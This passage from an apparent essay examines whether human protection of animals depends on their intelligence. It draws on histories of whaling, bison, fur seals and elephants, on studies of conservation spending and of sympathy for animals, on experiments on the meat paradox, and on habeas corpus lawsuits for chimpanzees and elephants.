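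Other whale populations have barely begun to recover. Rand estimates that there were about 4,000 Antarctic blue whales in 2024, or 2% of the original number, and that a full recovery will take more than a century. The Independent reports that only 384 North Atlantic right whales remain and that ships and fishing gear still kill them. In 2012 scientists estimated that there were about 30 right whales in the eastern North Pacific population. Whale populations therefore differ on the second level of sparing, which is whether their numbers hold.

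Norway, Japan and Iceland still hunt whales commercially:

- **Norway** set a quota of 1,641 minkes for 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Norway Reopens Annual Whale Hunt Despite Pressure to End Commercial Whaling*. It has killed more than 16,000 whales since the moratorium.
- **Japan** left the IWC in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters. ORCA's *Japan’s 2025 whaling season* reports that its offshore fleet took 293 whales in 2025 and produced about 1,530 tonnes of meat, well short of the industry's 2,000-tonne target.
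- **Iceland** had killed 80 fin whales by 9 September 2026, from a quota of 150. Its government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

Some Indigenous communities also hunt whales for food, which the moratorium allows.

Giving up whaling would now cost Iceland little. *Wanted Alive*, published by bioGraphic, reports that younger Icelanders eat less whale meat and that whale watching earns far more than whale hunting. Mountain gorillas also bring in more money alive than dead.

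### Other animals that people hunted for a product

**American bison.** Taylor (2023), an economist, treats the bison as a model case of near-extinction through overhunting. Perhaps 30 million lived in North America in the early 1800s. Around 1871, European tanners found a way to turn bison hides into tough leather for factory belts and other uses, and commercial hunters killed most of the remaining animals in little more than a decade. Some US Army officers welcomed the slaughter because it took food from the Native peoples they were fighting. Few near-extinctions have involved people with a reason to want the animals gone, and even these officers' real targets were people. Fewer than 1,000 bison remained by the late 1880s. A few ranchers had kept small herds, a wild remnant survived in Yellowstone, and campaigners later built up new herds. Most of the several hundred thousand bison alive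 today are livestock.

Hunters killed northern elephant seals for oil until people thought the species was extinct. In 1892 a Smithsonian expedition found fewer than ten on a Mexican island and killed most of them for the museum's collection. The collectors were very interested in the seals, and they expected the species to die out anyway. A few dozen probably survived elsewhere. Mexico protected the species in 1922, and there are now around 200,000 seals.

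**Sea otters and fur seals.** By 1911 the fur trade had reduced sea otters from at least 150,000 to fewer than 2,000. Fur seals were also declining quickly because crews shot them at sea, killing nursing mothers and losing many of the bodies. That year the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada) signed a treaty that banned hunting either animal in the open sea. In return, countries with seal breeding islands shared the sealskins they took on land. The United States, for example, gave Japan and Canada 15% each.

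The fur seal treaty worked where the whaling treaty failed because it had only four parties, people could count the seals on the beaches, and the countries that gave up hunting at sea got something in return. These countries weren't acting out of mercy, since the harvest on land went on for decades.

Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee, weighed several tonnes and lived around a few islands in the Bering Sea. European explorers found it in 1741, and it was extinct by about 1768. Crews on their way to hunt sea otters killed sea cows for meat. Otter fur paid for the voyages, so the crews kept coming even as the sea cows ran out. Similarly, whalers could keep killing the last blue whales because hunting fin whales paid for their voyages.

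Ivory hunters helped cut the African elephant population from about 1.3 million in 1979 to roughly 600,000 a decade later. Governments banned the international ivory trade in 1989, and poaching fell in many places. It rose again from the mid-2000s as Asian buyers became richer, and by 2016 only about 415,000 elephants remained in surveyed areas. China closed its legal ivory market at the end of 2017. Campaigners for these bans emphasized elephants' intelligence and family bonds, but poachers kept killing elephants while the price of ivory was high.

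### Dolphins and porpoises in fishing nets

Hunters want something from the animal they kill, but the baiji, a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze River, died out mainly because of people who were trying to catch fish. Hooks, nets and electric fishing killed many baiji, while ships and dams made the river worse for the rest. China legally protected the species, but the fishing went on. A 2006 survey of the river found no baiji.

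The vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in Mexico's Gulf of California, is also close to extinction. It drowns in nets set for shrimp and for totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder smugglers sell in China for very high prices. The vaquita population has fallen from nearly 600 in 1997 to about ten now. Mexico has banned the nets in the vaquita's range, but illegal fishing has continued. In 2017 scientists tried to move some vaquitas into a protected enclosure but gave up after one died.

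Dolphins in the eastern Pacific fared much better. Tuna there often swim beneath dolphins, so from the late 1950s crews set nets around the dolphins to catch the tuna. This killed more than six million dolphins, hundreds of thousands a year at the peak. A 1972 US law put pressure on the fleet, and crews increasingly lowered one edge of the net to let dolphins out. In 1988, secretly filmed footage of dying dolphins caused an outcry, and two years later the largest US canners stopped buying tuna caught this way. Deaths have since fallen by more than 99%, to around a thousand a year.

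The baiji, the vaquita and the Pacific dolphins are all intelligent animals, so intelligence can't explain why only the Pacific dolphins got effective help. The tuna fleet could release dolphins and still sell tuna, and shoppers could refuse to buy from companies that didn't. Fishers in the Gulf of California had no equally cheap alternative, and people who buy smuggled swim bladders don't base their purchases on whether the fishing harms vaquitas.

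Intelligence did not protect any species in the table below while killing it was very profitable and nobody was enforcing a limit. Intelligence may have helped whales, elephants and the dolphins caught in tuna nets later by winning public sympathy, though the animals' looks and the humpback's song helped too.

| Animal | Main cause of decline | Lowest number | What ended or slowed it | Did intelligence play a part? |
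|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic blue whale | Hunting for oil and meat | About 418 | Scarcity, then legal protection | Little, if any |
| Minke whale | Hunting for meat | Never close to extinction | The moratorium, in most countries | Possibly, through public feeling |
| American bison | Hunting for hides | Under 1,000 | Scarcity, then private herds and parks | No |
| Northern elephant seal | Hunting for oil | A few dozen | Scarcity, then legal protection | No |
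| Sea otter | Hunting for fur | Under 2,000 | Scarcity and the 1911 treaty | No |
| African elephants | Hunting for ivory, loss of land | About 415,000 in 2016 | Trade bans and guards, only partly | Possibly, through campaigns |
| Steller's sea cow | Hunting for meat | 0 | Extinction | No |
| Baiji | Fishing gear, ships and dams | 0, as far as anyone knows | Probable extinction | No |
| Vaquita | Fishing nets | About 10 | Net bans, only partly | Too little to stop the decline |
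| Eastern Pacific dolphins | Tuna nets | Worst-hit population down about 80% | Better methods, law and shoppers | Probably, through public feeling |

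## Do people protect animals for their intelligence, their looks or their likeness to humans?

Public sympathy probably helped bring about the ban on commercial whaling, and it changed how tuna fleets treat dolphins. Whales and dolphins are clever, but they are also large and graceful, and they nurse their young as people do. Apes share some of these qualities and look far more like us. So people may protect these animals for their intelligence, their charisma (a species' appeal to the public), or their likeness to humans.

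The evidence suggests that intelligence is one reason people protect animals but, contrary to the sparing argument, not the main one. In experiments, people are more reluctant to harm an unfamiliar animal if they believe it is clever. But conservation money goes mainly to large, familiar animals, many of which people don't consider clever, and learning that an animal is intelligent has little effect on people who already eat it.

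### Telling the causes apart

One approach is to find animals in which these qualities don't go together. The ratings of intelligence and charisma below are rough.

| Animal | Intelligence | Charisma | Last shared an ancestor with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Very high | High | About 7 million years ago |
| Long-tailed macaque | High | Moderate | About 30 million years ago |
| Rat | Moderate | Low | About 90 million years ago |
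| Pig | High | Moderate | Slightly over 90 million years ago |
| Giant panda | Nothing special, as far as anyone knows | Very high | Slightly over 90 million years ago |
| Octopus | High | Mixed | More than 500 million years ago |

Pigs and pandas are equally distant relatives of ours, so kinship can't explain why people treat them so differently. Rats are slightly more closely related to us than dogs, elephants or whales are, yet people poison rats and campaign to protect whales.

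Researchers can also compare hundreds of species and adjust for their other qualities, as in the studies of brain size and extinction. This method fails when the qualities nearly always occur together. If the only intelligent animals in a sample were apes and elephants, which are also large, researchers could not tell whether donors cared about intelligence or size.

An experiment avoids that problem. A psychologist invents an animal, describes it as clever to half the participants and stupid to the rest, and keeps everything else the same. Any difference in the answers must then come from the description or chance. But participants give up nothing by being kind to an imaginary animal, so spending records are a useful check.

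### Where conservation money goes

Since 1982, US law has required officials to consider only scientific criteria when deciding which species to list as endangered. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, the economists Metrick and Weitzman (1996) examined what influences these decisions and the spending that follows. They compared "scientific" characteristics, such as how endangered a species is, with "visceral" ones, such as its size and whether people see it as a higher form of life. The visceral characteristics mattered much more. In an earlier paper, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, they reported that governments even spent more on animals at lower risk of extinction.

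Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) reports that state and local governments spent $12.6 million on the grizzly bear between 1989 and 1991, although it had healthy populations in Alaska and Canada. They spent less than $10,000 on the sand skink, a genetically distinctive Florida lizard in real danger of extinction.

Borck, in *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, repeated the analysis with 678 vulnerable vertebrates. For animals of the same length (55 cm) and the same level of danger, the model gave these chances of being on the list:

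- birds, 72%;
- reptiles, 64%;
- mammals, 59%;
- fish, 38%;
- amphibians, 17%.

Mammals rank below reptiles, so the ranking doesn't follow intelligence. Among the listed species, those twice as long received about 57% more spending on average, although large animals may simply cost more to save. Borck also confirmed that less endangered species received more money. This may be because people protect popular animals before they become very rare.

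A much larger analysis found less favouritism among vertebrates. Moore, Stokes and colleagues, in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, studied listing decisions for tens of thousands of North American species, including plants and invertebrates, and spending on listed species from 1993 to 2016. They found no clear difference in spending between mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, after adjusting for factors such as range and threat. But their estimates imply that agencies spent about seven times as much on a mammal as on an otherwise similar invertebrate. How often books mention a species, a rough measure of fame, had only a tiny effect. (They didn't include body length, so they did not retest the earlier finding about size.)

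Affection can't explain all of this spending. Five kinds of salmon and their relatives received almost 40% of the money in Moore and colleagues' data, and people value those fish for food and sport. Species that conflicted with economic development also received more money.

Global conservation funding follows a similar pattern. In *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (2025), Guenard, Hughes and colleagues analysed about 14,600 conservation projects that received just under $2 billion over 25 years. Only about 6% of threatened species received any of the money, while 29% of it went to species of "least concern", the safest category on the Red List. Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species* reports that vertebrates received 82.9% of the total. Large-bodied species make up about a third of mammals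 but received 86% of the funding for mammals, according to The Guardian's *Most conservation funds go to large vertebrates at expense of 'neglected' species* (2025).

Reptiles provide a good test because few people think of any reptile as clever. The University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025) reports that 87% of conservation funding for reptiles went to the seven species of marine turtle, although more than a thousand lizards and snakes are threatened. Sea turtles are large, familiar and harmless. Plants are a clearer case because they have no intelligence. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites research showing that plants with attractive flowers received more funding regardless of their extinction risk.

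These studies show that people will spend heavily on an animal, or even a plant, without thinking it is intelligent. They did not measure intelligence, so they can't rule out that it has an effect.

### Charisma brings attention but not always safety

*The paradoxical extinction of the most charismatic animals* (Courchamp, Jaric and colleagues, 2018) combined four sources to rank the animals the Western public finds most appealing. The sources were an online survey of 4,522 people, a survey of 224 schoolchildren in France, Spain and England, the animals shown on the websites of zoos in the world's 100 largest cities, and the animals on the covers of Disney and Pixar films. The top ten, in order, were the tiger, lion, elephant, giraffe, leopard, panda, cheetah, polar bear, grey wolf and gorilla.

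The original list includes elephants and gorillas, which are famous for their intelligence, but not chimpanzees or any whale or dolphin. *The twenty most charismatic species* (Albert, Luque and Courchamp, 2018) extended the list to twenty animals. *Ethics and Care* counts 19 of them as large, 18 as mammals and 17 as land animals. Survey respondents could describe their choices as rare, endangered, beautiful, cute, impressive or dangerous. "Intelligent" wasn't an option, so the answers can't show how much intelligence adds to an animal's appeal.

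Popularity doesn't seem to stop poachers, or farmers who want an animal's habitat. Every animal in the top ten except the wolf was in one of the Red List's three threatened categories. Tigers had fallen to less than 7% of their historic numbers, and direct killing was among the main threats to the group.

Many people also don't know that these animals are in trouble. When Courchamp and colleagues asked 96 students in Los Angeles whether each animal was threatened, about half the answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that people judge an animal's numbers by how often they see pictures of it. Volunteers in France saw an average of 4.4 lions a day in places such as advertisements, books and toys. Their guess is reasonable, but the study can't show that the pictures caused the wrong answers, and most people did know that pandas, tigers and polar bears are threatened.

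Charisma has greatly helped the giant panda, which has no reputation for intelligence. Fewer than 2,000 were left in the wild, but their numbers were rising. Protected areas covered 62% of the panda's range and 82% of the lion's, but only 24% of the western gorilla's, despite the gorilla's intelligence. These percentages also depend on a country's wealth and the size of a species' range, so they are weak evidence about people's motives.

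### Sympathy for close relatives

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, tested the effect of kinship with humans across 52 species, from humans and chimpanzees to beetles, plants and a fungus. The 2,347 European adults in the final sample each saw 22 pairs of photographs. One group chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better, and the other chose the one they would save from death.

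A species' score is the share of its pairings that it won. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91, and compassion scores, which come from the life-or-death question, ranged from 0.08 to 0.79. Both fell as evolutionary distance from humans increased, then levelled off at roughly 600 million years. The two scores had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so people mostly wanted to save the animals they felt they understood.

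To reduce the effects of charisma, the team left out domestic species, used photographs of adults only, and replaced some famous species with less famous relatives, for example using the beluga whale instead of the bottlenose dolphin. But they couldn't separate kinship from looks, because our close relatives usually look more like us. They suggest that people respond to visible features they share with an animal, such as a head with eyes and a mouth, rather than to ancestry itself.

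Kinship is also a poor guide to how people choose between one mammal and another. On the team's fitted curve, 100 million years of separation from humans lowers an animal's empathy score by only about 0.11 and its compassion score by about 0.07. Those 100 million years cover nearly the whole difference in kinship between a chimpanzee and an elephant. The total drop along the curve is large mainly because the curve runs from apes to plants, which split from our lineage about 1.5 billion years ago. Kinship helps to explain why people would save a gorilla before a beetle, but not why they prefer pandas to pigs.

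Some species received much more or less compassion than the curve predicts. Ticks received far less than other animals at the same distance, presumably because they are parasites. Oak trees received more than other plants, and the great white shark also did well, although it can kill people. Sharks and oaks are both large, and size matters in the spending data too.

### Which parts of an animal's mind people care about

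The cleanest evidence that intelligence matters comes from an experiment about an imaginary animal. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) told 59 Americans about "trablans", a species that scientists had discovered on another planet. Half the participants read that trablans use tools and solve problems, while the rest read that they can't learn even simple rules. The scientists in the story had enough food but were considering hunting trablans to make their supplies last longer.

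Of the people who read about clever trablans, 94% voted against the hunt, compared with 61% of those who read about stupid ones. On a seven-point scale of how much protection trablans deserved, the averages were 5.2 and 3.7. The effect size (*d*), which is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers, was 0.84. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. A follow-up study found that intelligence still mattered when the scientists in the story were running out of food.

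Intelligence therefore has an effect of its own, but most of the restraint in this experiment did not depend on it. If 61% of people would spare even stupid trablans, then about two-thirds of those who voted to spare the clever ones would probably have spared stupid ones too. The sample was small, so the true effect of intelligence could be much larger or smaller.

"Intelligence" also covers several abilities, and people don't value them equally. In *When is it wrong to eat animals?*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2020) gave 454 British students, in two groups, descriptions of imaginary animals that either had or lacked one of 16 characteristics. The students rated how wrong it would be to eat each animal, how guilty they would feel about eating it, and how well it could think and feel.

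In the first group, empathy, moral behaviour, negative emotions and social bonds had the most effect on how wrong it seemed to eat an animal. Tool use, spatial reasoning and play had the least. Characteristics that made an animal seem better able to feel also tended to make eating it seem more wrong, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.62 in the two groups. For characteristics that made an animal seem better able to think, the correlations were −0.21 and −0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero with only 16 characteristics.

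Both sets of findings can be right. Someone who reads that trablans are "intelligent and inquisitive" may assume that they also suffer more, and object to the hunt for that reason. If so, part of the apparent respect for intelligence is concern about suffering.

### Pigs, octopuses and laboratory monkeys

People treat some clever animals very badly when they have a use for them.

**Pigs.** People slaughter roughly 1.5 billion pigs a year. Pigs can learn to move a cursor on a screen with a joystick, and Piazza and Loughnan note that they match and sometimes beat dogs in tests of mental ability. The species survives in enormous numbers, so pigs do very well on the first two levels of sparing, but only because people breed them for meat. Most live crowded indoors and control almost nothing in their lives. More than a billion people belong to religions that forbid pork, but those rules don't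 come from respect for the pig's mind. Similarly, Hindus who protect cows don't do so because cows are cleverer than pigs.

Octopuses are one of the best tests of whether intelligence alone is enough to make people protect an animal, because they are so distantly related to us that kinship gives people hardly any reason to care about them. An octopus can open a jar to reach food, and some carry coconut shells to use as shelters. People still eat them, and the world's reported catch roughly doubled between 1980 and 2014, to about 355,000 tonnes a year. That is nearly 180 million octopuses if the average animal weighs 2 kg.

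**Laboratory monkeys.** US laboratories have used roughly 60,000 to 75,000 monkeys a year in recent official counts, not including animals held for breeding or later use. Many are long-tailed macaques. Companies test drugs on these monkeys because their bodies work so much like ours. The price of a macaque rose to many thousands of dollars when COVID-19 research increased demand and China stopped exporting monkeys. The Red List has classified the long-tailed macaque as Endangered since 2022, and trapping for laboratories is one threat to the species.

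The United States has stopped invasive experiments on chimpanzees, and it may have helped them that they are cleverer and closer to us than macaques. But laboratories also needed chimpanzees much less, and it is hard to tell how much each reason contributed. Regulators have begun to reduce some tests on monkeys too. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would phase out animal testing for antibody drugs, partly because it expects newer methods to predict human reactions better and cost less.

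### Thinking less of the animals people eat

Most people care about animals to some degree, and most people eat them. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. People can ease the conflict by believing that the animals they eat don't have much of a mind.

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated two studies from a 2012 paper by Brock Bastian and colleagues, using 959 American meat-eaters. In the first study, people rated the mental abilities of 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, and their own willingness to eat them. People tended to be less willing to eat the animals that were rated as having more mental ability (a correlation of −0.45 across the animals, compared with −0.42 in the original). But this doesn't show which came first. People may avoid eating animals they think are clever, or they may play down the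 minds of animals they already eat.

The second study was an experiment, so it could separate the two. Each participant saw a picture of a cow and a picture of a lamb. The caption said that one would move to another field and eat grass, while the other would go to an abattoir and then to supermarkets as meat. The researchers chose at random which animal would die. Participants credited the animal bound for slaughter with slightly less mind, although the caption gave no information about its abilities.

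The effect size was 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original study of 66 people. The effect is well established but small, with average ratings of 4.66 and 4.81 on a seven-point scale. A difference this small can't by itself explain why people accept the slaughter of 1.5 billion pigs. Eating an animal for years may have a larger effect than reading a caption, but this experiment didn't test that.

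People can also accept that an animal is clever but ignore this when judging how wrong it is to eat or mistreat it. In their second study, Piazza and Loughnan described pigs, tapirs or fictional animals called trablans to about 150 pork-eaters in Britain as either smarter or less smart than dogs. Participants read that pigs are eaten in the West, tapirs in Asia and South America, and trablans by settlers on another planet. They believed the descriptions, and rated clever pigs about as intelligent as clever tapirs. The description of intelligence changed how wrong they thought it was to eat and mistreat tapirs and trablans, but made no detectable difference for pigs.

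In a preliminary study, 89 people read the "clever" description, and the animals' moral standing averaged 78 out of 100 for tapirs, 74 for trablans and 49 for pigs. A third study found that people expected news of pigs' intelligence to cause a lot of concern, but showed little concern when they read it themselves.

Familiarity could also explain the difference. British people know pigs well and have probably settled their opinions of them, but few have thought about tapirs, so one paragraph could more easily change their minds about tapirs. Testing a familiar animal that the participants don't eat, such as a horse, would help separate familiarity from self-interest. The large replication by Jacobs and colleagues covered only the 2012 studies, so the finding about pigs and tapirs rests on much smaller samples. If it holds, an animal's intelligence has the most effect on people who would give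 up nothing by respecting it.

### Do people change as they learn more?

Opinions about pigs may change. Scientists have learned a great deal about animal minds in recent decades, and one could reasonably reply to these experiments that moral concern takes years to catch up. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, writes that people often feel more compassion and respect when they learn about the intelligence of octopuses or the cooperation of bees.

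Attitudes toward animals have changed. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who considered medical testing on animals morally acceptable fell from 65% in 2001 to 51% in 2017. In a 2023 survey across the European Union, 84% of people wanted better protection for farmed animals, slightly more than in 2015.

Octopuses are the best example of people protecting an animal after learning more about it. Britain extended its animal welfare law to them in 2022, after a scientific review concluded that they can probably feel pain and pleasure. Washington and California banned octopus farming in 2024, but neither state had any octopus farms, and fishers there can still catch wild octopuses.

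Diets have changed much less. Gallup found that 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4% in 2023. The number of pigs slaughtered worldwide each year has grown by hundreds of millions since 2000, mostly because there are more people and many are richer. Farmers in the European Union still send more than 200 million pigs to slaughter each year, although most Europeans express concern for farmed animals in polls.

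It is also unclear whether learning about animal minds caused the change in attitudes. Americans were more positive about wolves and coyotes in 2014 than in 1978, but also about sharks, bats and vultures, which few people admire for their intelligence. Some researchers think attitudes changed mainly because people moved to cities and became richer and better educated, so fewer of them depend on animals for a living or lose livestock to them.

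The difference between children and adults is also evidence against a simple link between knowledge of animals and concern for them. In a study published in 2021, the psychologist Matti Wilks and colleagues asked American children aged five to nine whether they would save people or animals from a sinking boat. Most of the children chose to save ten pigs over one human, while almost all adults chose one human over even a hundred pigs. Adults presumably know more about pigs than the children do, but they have also spent many more years eating pigs and learning that human lives come first.

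People have been more willing to improve how farms treat pigs than to stop eating them. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved a law banning shops from selling pork if the mother pigs had lived in very small crates. Voters could support the law and still buy bacon, at a somewhat higher price.

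## What have legal campaigns for apes, elephants and whales won?

California's pork law limited what farmers can do to pigs but left the pigs as property, as nearly all animal welfare laws do. Since 2013 a group of American lawyers has gone further, arguing that some animals are intelligent enough to have a right to liberty and that judges should order zoos and laboratories to give them up. These suits are an unusually direct test of the sparing argument, because judges hear evidence about an animal's mind and then decide whether it entitles the animal to liberty.

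Judges in the United States have so far refused every petition for apes, elephants and whales that they have decided. A few courts in other countries have helped individual animals. Laws and official policies have helped hundreds more, mostly where people no longer had much use for them.

### The argument from autonomy

In most legal systems, an owner may have to feed an animal and not torture it, but the animal can't go to court to enforce those duties. Legal personhood, the ability to hold legal rights, could change that. It isn't limited to humans, since companies have it too.

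The suits come from the Nonhuman Rights Project, which the American lawyer Steven Wise founded. They rely on habeas corpus, an old court procedure in which a judge makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Somebody else can bring the case on the prisoner's behalf, which suits clients who can't speak. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Habeas corpus protects liberty, which matters to any being that can direct its own life.
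2. Chimpanzees and elephants can direct their own lives.
3. Judges developed habeas corpus, and they have extended it before, notably to enslaved people.
4. So judges should extend it to these animals.

Judges rarely dispute the evidence of the animals' mental abilities. *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (Berkenkotter, 2025) summarises sworn statements from seven biologists, who said elephants are self-aware, feel empathy and have some awareness of death. They also said elephants communicate with up to 47 types of call and more than 300 gestures, signals and postures.

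The lawyers deliberately leave cruelty out of the argument. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, former New York judge Eugene Fahey (2026) recalls that the petitions for the first two chimpanzees challenged the detention itself and did not allege abuse or ask for better care. A larger cage would therefore not have resolved the complaint.

### Chimpanzees in New York and Michigan

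Those two chimpanzees were Tommy, who lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot, and Kiko, who lived in a caged storefront in Niagara Falls. Trial judges denied both petitions because a chimpanzee is not a "person". In 2014 an appeals court in Albany agreed in Tommy's case, adding that chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties". Another appeals court rejected Kiko's case because the lawyers wanted to move him to a sanctuary, and habeas corpus is for ending confinement, not changing its conditions.

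A second round of petitions also failed, and in 2018 New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal. Fahey, then a judge on that court, voted with the others but wrote separately that a chimpanzee is clearly not just a thing.

Hercules and Leo were chimpanzees used at Stony Brook University in research on how chimpanzees walk. In April 2015 Justice Barbara Jaffe ordered the university to come to court and defend holding them. The order mentioned a "writ of habeas corpus", and news outlets announced that a judge had recognised chimpanzees as persons. Jaffe struck out the phrase the next day. In July she ruled against the chimpanzees because the decision in Tommy's case bound her. They reached a sanctuary in Georgia in 2018 anyway, because the Louisiana research centre that owned them had decided to retire all of its roughly 220 chimpanzees.

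The latest chimpanzee suit concerns seven animals at the DeYoung Family Zoo, a private roadside zoo in Michigan. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2025), Judge Matthew Ackerman wrote for a unanimous appeals court that the common law treats animals as property. He refused to make an exception for "intelligent" animals because he saw no natural limit to it, noting, in a quotation from the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, that even a dog can tell being kicked from being stumbled over.

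On 17 July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). Justice Elizabeth Welch, the only dissenter, said the court should consider whether modern science ought to change the law, but she did not say that chimpanzees should win. In August, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2026) asked the court to reconsider. The DeYoung Family Zoo (2026) replied that the case could achieve nothing, because "the one thing that these chimpanzees will never be is free."

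Zoos have made this objection in several suits, and judges have often accepted it. It is uncomfortable because people left these animals unable to live safely in the wild by capturing them or breeding them in cages, and that inability is now a reason for denying them the writ.

### Happy and the other elephants

In 2018, the Nonhuman Rights Project sued on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo in New York. She was an ideal client. In an experiment published in 2006, she had passed a standard test of self-recognition by repeatedly touching a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror. By the time New York's highest court ruled, she was living apart from the zoo's only other elephant because the two didn't get on.

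Happy lost in June 2022 by five votes to two, as Dhanis and Nerozzi (2022) reported. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but gave several reasons for refusing the writ:

- Habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", so an animal's intelligence or autonomy doesn't qualify it.
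- Animals can't take on legal duties.
- The lawyers wanted to move Happy from one confinement to another, which is not release.
- A win for Happy would invite suits over farm animals, pets and laboratory animals, with no clear rule for deciding which species qualify.
- Such a large change should come from the legislature.

DiFiore's fourth reason was the risk of an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society," including on property rights, farming and medical research. She pointed out that people routinely keep cows, pigs and chickens in far tighter confinement than Happy's. The majority took this as a reason to rule against Happy, though it could also be a reason to help farm animals. Similarly, meat-eaters in Piazza and Loughnan's experiments accepted that pigs are clever but gave it little weight.

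Dissenting from DiFiore's opinion, Judge Rowan Wilson relied on the history of the writ. In 1772 an English judge used it to free James Sommersett, an enslaved man whose owner had put him on a ship to Jamaica for sale. New York judges later used it to free eight people whom a slaveholder was taking from Virginia to Texas. The law treated enslaved people as property, but that did not always defeat the writ. Courts had also used it to move children from one guardian to another, so using it to order a transfer to a sanctuary wouldn't be so strange.

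Wilson wanted judges to weigh the value of confining a particular animal against the harm to it. Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, wrote that Happy was "held in an environment that is unnatural to her" (quoted in BioEdge). The majority called the comparison with enslaved people, and with abused women and children, "odious". Ackerman later made a better objection in the Michigan case. He argued that slavery was an atrocity because the law treated people as property, so ending it corrected a mistake about human beings and did not extend personhood beyond them. This explains why slavery was wrong, but it doesn't fully answer Wilson, who argued that judges could grant the writ while the law still treated people as property.

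The two dissents encouraged campaigners. Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) called the case a potential turning point because the arguments no longer seemed "off the wall". Most judges elsewhere have not followed the dissenters. In January 2025 all six participating justices of Colorado's Supreme Court ruled against five elderly elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Justice Berkenkotter wrote that the state's habeas corpus law covers a "person", meaning a human being, and so excludes animals, however sophisticated they are.

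The trial judge in Colorado accepted, for the sake of argument, that everything the lawyers said about the elephants was true. On that basis, the elephants would have been better off in a sanctuary. The case still failed, partly because the zoo was keeping them lawfully.

In Pennsylvania, the Nonhuman Rights Project sued on behalf of five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh Zoo. In October, Kunselman (2026) dismissed the appeal, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, in a few lines, calling the elephants "certain chattels that the Zoo owns". She adopted the reasoning of the trial judge, who had called the elephants "extraordinary" and the campaign's goal "laudable".

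The most important open case concerns Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants who have lived at the Honolulu Zoo since 1982 and 1992. Two lower courts ruled against them, but the state's Supreme Court agreed to take the case, as reported in June (McKay, 2026, *Hawaii's Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants' Bid for Freedom*). It heard arguments on 9 November 2026 and had not ruled by mid-November. The elephants' lawyers contrasted the zoo's 1.5-acre enclosure with the 6,400 acres the elephants could roam in the wild (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*). The city's lawyer said that a ruling for the elephants would fundamentally alter animal welfare law (blooloop, 2026, *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*).

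### Whales and dolphins in court

Lawyers had tried to sue on behalf of whales well before Tommy's case. *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2004, named all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises as the plaintiff. Their self-appointed lawyer wanted to stop the US Navy from using a powerful low-frequency sonar that could injure them or disrupt their feeding and mating.

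The judges said that nothing in the US Constitution prevents Congress from letting animals sue. Infants and companies can sue through other people, and so could a whale. But none of the environmental laws the lawyer cited allowed it. If Congress had wanted to take such an extraordinary step, the court said, it "could, and should, have said so plainly". Berkenkotter repeated that line in ruling against the Colorado elephants.

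Environmental groups that sued over the same sonar in their own names did much better. They won a court order in 2003, and the Navy agreed to use the sonar only in part of the Pacific. The case helped whales without anyone having to decide whether they have rights.

In *Tilikum v. SeaWorld*, filed in 2011, the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals argued that SeaWorld was breaking the US Constitution's ban on slavery by keeping five orcas and making them perform. A judge dismissed the case within months, ruling that the ban covers only people.

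SeaWorld later changed its orca policy for other reasons. The 2013 documentary *Blackfish* told the story of Tilikum, who had killed a trainer, and visitor numbers fell. In 2016 the company announced that it would stop breeding orcas. It kept the orcas it had, and Tilikum died in a SeaWorld tank in 2017.

### Must a rights-holder be able to bear duties?

The argument that the Albany court used against Tommy has become a standard reason for refusing the writ. It has three steps:

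1. Legal persons have duties as well as rights.
2. No chimpanzee or elephant can take on legal duties.
3. So no chimpanzee or elephant can be a legal person with a right to liberty.

It rests on the idea of a social contract, in which people accept limits on their freedom in return for the protection of the law. Ackerman quoted the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people couldn't make a covenant with animals because animals don't understand our speech.

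But newborn babies and people with advanced dementia can't bear duties either, and a court would hear a habeas corpus case for any of them. Welch raised this problem in her Michigan dissent and cited philosophers who had told the court that no classical social contract theorist derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. John Locke, for instance, thought people had natural rights before there were any governments.

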